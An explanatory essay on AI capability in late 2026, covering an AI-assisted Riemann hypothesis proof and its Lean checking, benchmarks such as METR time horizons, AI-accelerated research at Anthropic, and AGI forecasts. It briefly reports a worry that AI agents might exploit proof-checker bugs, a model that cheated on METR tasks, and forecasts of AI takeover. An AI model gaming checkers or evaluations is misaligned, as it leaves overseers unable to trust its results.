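Progress on the Riemann hypothesis came quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic asked its model Claude to prove it. Claude failed but produced a related result that nobody had asked for, and Scientific American reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). One proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about where the zeros of the zeta function can be. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at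 Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

Alpöge chose the starting point, a method Sergei Stepanov had found decades earlier for proving an analogue of the hypothesis in a different kind of number system. The method depends on counting the same solution many times, and there is no obvious way to do that with whole numbers. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified case, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then found a way to imitate the repeated counting with theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. To study the primes up to a number $X$, it proposed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts, or about a million when $X$ is a trillion. Alpöge wrote that by the end Claude "far outpaced me".

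*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how the rest of the argument works. The chains limit how far certain sums over primes can stray in one direction, across stretches arbitrarily far along the number line. A zero to the right of Riemann's vertical line would eventually break that limit, so there can't be one. The remaining zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so there are none to the left either.

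The proof seems to be mostly a new combination of existing tools, though a chain that long is close to a new idea. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Claude and Alpöge appear to have found a connection, so their proof is weak evidence against Lerchner's suggestion that AI can combine human concepts but can't form new ones. Mathematicians might still find a new concept in it once they understand it better.

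The proof is also harder to credit to AI alone than the unit distance result, because Alpöge had hoped since childhood to work on the problem and knew which ideas were worth combining. But without Claude, no one had found a complete proof in 167 years. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alessandro Maria Masullo has been working without AI on a separate 940-page attempt, which Masullo himself says has problems and is far from ready.

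### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, far too much for a person to read. Lean has a small program called the kernel, which checks that every step follows from the axioms of logic. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked:

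1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement and not some easier one.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

A bug in a checker could still let a false proof through. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. So Breitner had just created con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche checked the whole Riemann proof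 in three minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

Most of the proof's length turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein tried six kernels on the shorter version, and all six accepted it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

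Checking a proof doesn't explain it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from AI models, but its 22 November version still relied on 13 statements that it didn't prove in ordinary mathematical language. Tao said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. This is a fair complaint about what the proof had given mathematicians by then, but not a reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had been able to study the proof for only a few days, so understanding may come later.

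### A search for unusual curves

The day before Alpöge's announcement, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, described a different search as an example of AI's current limits. The search concerns elliptic curves, which are equations of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. Mathematicians look for solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are each a whole number or a fraction.

One example is $y^2 = x^3 - 2$, which has the solution $x=3$, $y=5$. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at $x=1.29$, $y=0.383$, which is another solution. Similar steps produce all the others. This curve has rank 1 because a single starting point is enough. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on.

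Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose to 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and then 31, and by November three curves of rank at least 32 were known. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part in the search, estimated that people with AI tools had searched about 10 billion billion curves by then.

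The new records all use a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular surface to find promising curves. Li found several more useful surfaces to which the same technique applies. Nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank, and searching can't settle the question, because finding a curve of rank 33 would leave open whether one of rank 34 exists. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks an answer would need a new idea, and Butler's colleague Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

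The AI-assisted search took a record that had risen by one in 18 years and raised it by three in a few months, but it didn't bring mathematicians visibly closer to an answer. However, the column was soon out of date as evidence of what AI in general can't do, because the Riemann proof appeared the next day and depended on an idea that no search through examples could have supplied.

### Work that a client or colleague would accept

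AI does much worse on ordinary professional projects. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the brief and files a freelancer received and the work they were paid to produce. An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Human evaluators compare the two results, and the agent's score is the percentage of projects where they decide a reasonable client would consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

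In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 41.3% is closer to human performance than it looks, because a typical professional might score somewhat above 50%, not 100%. If two equally good freelancers did the same project, the second would match or beat the first at least half the time, since ties count as a success. Fable 5.2 still falls short of that level, and its failures may be worse than a professional's, because a client can use a slightly duller logo but not a video that stops halfway through.

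FrontierCode 2.0, a similar benchmark for software from the coding company Cognition, grades an AI's change to a project on whether a maintainer would accept it. A maintainer is the person who decides which changes go into a software project. A change can pass every automatic test and still fail this standard because, for example, it might copy code that already exists elsewhere in the project or fix one bug in a way that makes the next one harder to find. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Maintainers also reject plenty of changes written by people, so without a human score it is hard to say how far the model trails them.

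### The advantage of answers that are easy to check

AI's most impressive results have come in fields where a computer can check an answer and a failed attempt does little harm. Both conditions help during training, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and a chess program or a proof checker can supply millions of rewards without human review.

Automatic checkers also help when the model tackles a new problem. If a model succeeds on average once in 1,000 independent attempts, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one success, which an automatic checker will find. A person who spent half an hour judging each attempt would need 2,500 hours to review them all, more than a year of full-time work.

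AI companies already work on this scale. In September, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work at once for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. It would be impractical to have 10,000 architects design the same house and then build every design to compare them.

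AI's success in mathematics may have explanations other than how much of the subject is written down. AI companies have put enormous effort into mathematics, and they choose which successes to announce. Until November, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

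The unit distance result also shows that a model can make a discovery without an automatic checker, since people checked the proof after the model had found it. Training on problems with checkable answers had presumably taught the model ways of reasoning that it could use without a checker.

AI has also improved rapidly at work that can't be checked automatically. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge every result, the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Some of that gain may come from skills that models learned in programming, since an agent can write code to edit a video or analyse a spreadsheet.

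Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a wedding plan is hard to test when the couple can't try 5,000 versions and choose the best.

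### Is a new proof a response to the unforeseen?

Developers can build existing skills into a model, as Chollet warned, but they couldn't have supplied a proof that no one had, so finding one arguably counts as adaptation. Previous methods had failed, so the model had to find a different approach. In the unit distance problem, it also had to go against most experts, who thought Erdős's conjecture was probably true. By the standard of the robot that makes coffee with a pan and a sieve, this is very impressive adaptation.

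The case against is that the situation held no surprises. The model was given a statement to prove or disprove, and the rules of logic stayed the same. A wrong step did no harm and could be undone. Developers had also trained the model on huge numbers of mathematical problems, so it was prepared for this kind of work even if it had never seen this solution. Unlike the robot with brown tap water, a mathematician with a stated conjecture doesn't first have to notice that something is wrong.

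The argument for adaptation seems stronger if adapting means finding solutions that an AI's designers didn't foresee. Disproving an 80-year-old conjecture with tools from a distant field is about as good evidence of that ability as any test could provide. But it is weak evidence that AI can handle problems nobody has stated. A model could be extremely good at proofs and still fail to notice that a log file is in the wrong encoding.

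The Remote Labor Index doesn't test much of that either. Each project comes with a finished brief and the necessary files, and no client changes the requirements partway through.

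## What do capability trends say about the pace of progress?

The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is hard to extrapolate because no score can exceed 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long the tasks that an AI can complete would take a skilled person, which has no upper limit.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method:

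1. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt a task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people needed one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
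4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\,(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $H$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $H$ is 16 hours and $k$ is 0.6, the agent should succeed on 92% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

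A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's professionals are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the project would often be much quicker.

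*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed widely between them.

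### From three hours to eight

Suppose that the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. If the trend continues with a doubling time of $D$ months, it reaches a working day of eight hours after

$$D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{480}{186}\right) \approx 1.37\,D \text{ months}$$

A four-month doubling time gives 5.5 months, or late October 2026. A seven-month doubling time gives 9.6 months, or late February 2027.

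The starting point is also uncertain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at about four hours. Reaching eight hours would then take only one doubling, which would bring the dates forward to September and December 2026.

For longer tasks, the doubling time matters far more than the starting point. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 9.3 doublings. The faster trend would reach that length in mid-2029 and the slower one in late 2031.

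### A shortage of long tasks

By May 2026, METR's test had almost run out of tasks that were hard enough. Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so one more success would raise the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In June it couldn't produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated.

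METR published its newest measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This raises the limit on what METR can measure, but the lengths of the added tasks are estimates. Timing people on them would be very expensive, because having five people attempt one 200-hour task would take 1,000 hours of skilled work.

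Some abilities are still improving exponentially on the new tasks, but models did much worse on tasks that needed judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both skills matter for research, where someone has to decide which question is worth a month of work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is another measure of progress, and it doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's faster trend. This is only weak confirmation of that trend, because the rule comes from METR's own horizons.

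Epoch AI also looked for a change in the pace of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of one in three of four measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. People developed the reasoning technique, so this faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up AI research.

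### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure that effect directly at Anthropic and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, records of how much code Anthropic's staff wrote, and internal surveys. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

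The main public evidence is METR's graph of Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) gives the later trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

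Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, helped raise METR's estimate of the acceleration. The estimate is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic gave when it released a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks.

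METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic did use more compute, but the amount wasn't growing any faster than before. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

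If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the speed-up is 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that, so AI alone would have raised the pace to

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

or about 1.7 times the old one. The ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4. If AI accounted for only half of the speed-up, the central figure would drop to 1.45. These figures compare Anthropic with its own recent past, when its staff already had some help from AI, so the gain over research with no AI at all is probably larger.

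Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's reputation rather than on an argument.

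### Other explanations for the acceleration

Scores also jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. dprkay finds that a one-off jump, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one, fits METR's data quite well. Separating the jump from the trend matters for forecasting because the jump may not happen again. With 1.63 in place of 1.9, AI's contribution would be $1 + 0.8 \times 0.63$, or about 1.5.

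Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, not to help from AI. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They could be right even though METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, because a company can also spend money on staff and experiments.

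According to Infobae, METR also says its figure might be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

More direct measures of productivity vary widely. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median answer had been four times, according to The Decoder. By the second quarter of 2026, the company's developers were producing eight times as much code as before coding agents, but Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

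Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless argues that the amount of code is evidence about researchers' output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on work that AI can't speed up. If coding took no time, they could finish at most twice as many projects, so they would write at most twice as much code. Writing eight times as much means that they must have found ways to replace other work with more code, or that they write longer code for the same result. Assuming that each line is as useful as before, Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Some colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption seems doubtful because generated code can easily be wordier.

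A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot with a single well-defined task, and it compared two models, so it didn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

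That last comparison is becoming difficult to make. When METR ran a study in which software developers had to do some tasks without AI, many refused to take part. The developers who depend most on AI were probably the most likely to stay away, so METR thinks its estimate of the speed-up is too low (METR, 2026).

### Sixteen minutes of real work

OpenAI has published more about its own research than Anthropic has. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a November 2026 post, it estimated that its agents, working unaided, had completed 46% of the research tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work: the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

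Naam argues from such data that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. After adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. Horizons inferred from the Epoch index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

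A fixed 33-fold gap would only delay progress on real work. The gap equals about five doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. However, Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

METR had already made part of this argument, pointing out that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, which involve other people and goals that software can't score, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. It also times people who are new to the work. Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times as fast, which would shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold. So the two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, but anyone who reads METR's graph as a forecast of job automation will still be badly misled. Transformer's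 *Against the METR graph* complains that people often share the graph as such a forecast.

Naam's claim about slow growth is harder to assess. In seven months, OpenAI's agents went from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. On a curve with the steepness used earlier ($k = 0.6$), that gain equals 1.75 doublings of the time horizon, or one every four months. This assumes that researchers handed over similar tasks in both months, and they may not have. If the assumption is roughly right, the agents improved on long tasks at about the pace of the benchmark trend, while their reliability on short tasks improved slowly. Naam's figures would then be the right guide for work where mistakes have serious consequences.

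Unreliable agents can still speed up research a good deal. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes. The agent succeeds 46% of the time, and otherwise the researcher does the whole task. The average time is

$$0.25 + 0.54 \times 3 = 1.87 \text{ hours}$$

which makes the researcher 1.6 times as fast on such tasks. The real gain could be smaller if bad work is hard to spot, or larger if a failed attempt is partly useful. So OpenAI's success rates are compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, where staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

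### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

If AI makes research faster, better AI arrives sooner and makes research faster still. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's assessment. But the acceleration doesn't have to compound. A July 2026 note for METR by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham examines when it would sustain itself. A much simpler model shows what the answer depends on.

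Call a year of progress at the old pace one step. Each step makes the next one harder, so that it takes $d$ times as much work. It also yields better AI, which makes research $s$ times as fast. Meanwhile the company buys computers and hires people, which multiplies its resources by $g$ during the step. If one step took $T$ months, the next takes

$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times \frac{d}{s \times g}$$

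Suppose each step takes twice as much work as the last ($d = 2$) and the company's resources double every year. If AI doesn't help at all ($s = 1$), the two effects cancel and every step takes 12 months. That is the steady progress of the past, which needed ever more money. These are some other possibilities, with the length of each step in months:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Later steps |
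|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 1.3$, resources double every year | 12 | 9.2 | 8.3 | 7.9 | Level off at about 7.5 |
| $s = 1.3$, resources stop growing | 12 | 18.5 | 28.4 | 43.7 | Keep getting longer |
| $s = 2.2$, resources double every year | 12 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | Shrink towards zero |

In the first case, AI makes research faster at every step, but progress settles at a steady 1.6 times the old pace. This is because shorter steps leave less time to install computers and hire people, so resources grow less before the next, harder step. In the second case, progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research. Progress speeds up without limit only in the third case, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, because AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of each step.

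No real company could keep that up. The model assumes that a company can always make up for having half as many chips by doubling the help it gets from AI. But researchers need to run experiments, and some ideas work only at a scale that takes weeks of training to test. If every step needed three months of training runs that nobody could shorten, the third case would level off at four times the old pace, which is still very fast.

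AI's help may also vary from step to step. Once agents do nearly all the coding, making them code faster hardly matters, and researchers spend their time choosing problems and interpreting results. METR's November tasks suggest that models are still poor at this sort of judgment. As long as they are, $s$ should fall towards 1, but it could rise sharply if their judgment improved. METR saw signs at Anthropic that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

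Nobody outside the leading companies has good values for $s$ or $d$, and the companies may not have them either. It is also unclear how well people and AI can make up for a shortage of computing power, how long investors will keep paying for more of it, or how much a point on a benchmark index adds to a model's usefulness as a researcher. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

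With $s$ at about 1.33, the pace in the model levels off at 1.7 times the old one, and with $s$ at 2.2 it soon passes that level and keeps rising. METR's estimate of a year at 1.7 times the old pace therefore fits both an acceleration that is nearly over and one that has barely started. The scores of the next few generations of AI models should help to separate the two, since the pace would stay roughly constant in the first case and keep rising in the second.

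## When do experts expect AI to match or surpass people, and why do they disagree?

Forecasts of when AI will match people range from the present to the next century. Since METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November 2026, several well-known forecasters have moved their dates to 2027. The largest surveys of AI researchers point to the 2040s for one milestone and to around 2100 for another that sounds almost identical. The forecasts differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

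### What surveys and panels expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The next round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not release the results until September 2026. That round covered 1,580 researchers, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

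The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. Longterm Wiki has a copy of Metaculus's AGI question from 15 March 2026, when about 1,800 people had answered it. The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research. Its latest forecast is in the post *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026).

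| Date of forecast | Group | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Every task | 50% by 2042 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
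| March 2026 | Metaculus | One system passes four tests, including a long conversation and a robotics task | 50% by September 2032 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely during 2027 |
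| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Only the last two forecasts reflect METR's report and the proofs AI produced in the autumn, so the others may have changed since.

### The conditions attached to 2050

It is easy to misread LEAP's date as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. In fact, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered two questions. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, at some point before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The year 2050 is the median answer to when this will happen if it happens at all. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly

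$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they multiply medians that may come from different people. The milestone is also a matter of opinion. AGI could exist for years before most of the panel accepted it, or the panel could accept it too soon.

LEAP's main definition compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation and limits what the AI may cost. But a footnote in the same post describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard of skill, but the footnote sets no cost limit and would allow the system to fail completely at a few occupations. The footnote is probably a careless paraphrase, so the main definition is the better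 one to quote with the date.

Metaculus uses a very different standard, which Manifold, another forecasting site, reproduces in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A single system must hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car, and reach set scores on two older benchmarks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this definition is too strict because it requires robotics, and too easy because it doesn't require long projects or original science. A system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

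Another Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, drops the model car requirement and lowers the others. In Longterm Wiki's copy, the median is April 2028, more than four years earlier. The two copies may come from different months, but most of the gap is probably due to the different definitions.

### Every task or every occupation?

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task, and in 2024 the gap was still 56 years. The two milestones should arrive at about the same time, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation.

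*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the date for all occupations is later because someone must build the machines and businesses must also deploy them. That can't be right if respondents followed the instruction in both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption". The order of the questions may explain more. Before they considered all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a robot surgeon will probably see more obstacles than someone who reads "every task". Grace and colleagues themselves say they don't know the cause.

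Answers also depend on whether a question asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents in which year the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the others how likely it was within fixed periods. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that respondents asked for a year gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance that AI could do every task. Among those asked for a probability, the median chance was only 30% within 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. For occupations, the median for a 50% chance was 70 years among those asked for a year, while those asked for a probability gave a median chance of just 10% within 50 years.

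Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and found a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Journalists usually cite the same survey for the year 2047. Respondents differed widely around the median, with a quarter giving less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter giving more than 60%.

The exact years are therefore not very reliable. Changes between rounds are more informative, because the wording stayed much the same. The year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. The forecast wait fell from 38 years in 2022 to about 18 years in December 2024.

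### The case for 2027

Eli Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of METR's report. In August, even under their most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as the report implies. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The group estimated in several ways when AI will become a superhuman researcher. The simplest method extends recent progress in "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, and gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group also reran its main model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those futures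 was February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use figures from the same company over the same few months. The rerun is also questionable, because a model that gave what actually happened less than a 4% chance may be wrong, and the simulations that match will still contain its other mistakes. Lifland and colleagues admit that they haven't settled why their model failed. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

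Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, is even more alarmed. Speaking in a personal capacity, Christiano said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In a podcast with Patel, Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and called for a pause until developers are much better at controlling and securing their models. The forecast of disaster depends on how badly AI behaves and how well people defend themselves, as well as on how capable AI becomes. Mother Jones describes the six-month date as an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

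The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and thinks many forecasters are now making revisions they should have made months earlier. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI companies had already been describing a similar acceleration, yet the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

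Patel's change of mind had more to do with mathematics. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research may soon see a jump like the one in mathematics. The argument is strongest for the parts of AI research that a computer can score, such as making a program faster, and weaker for choosing a research direction, which METR's latest tasks suggest models still do badly.

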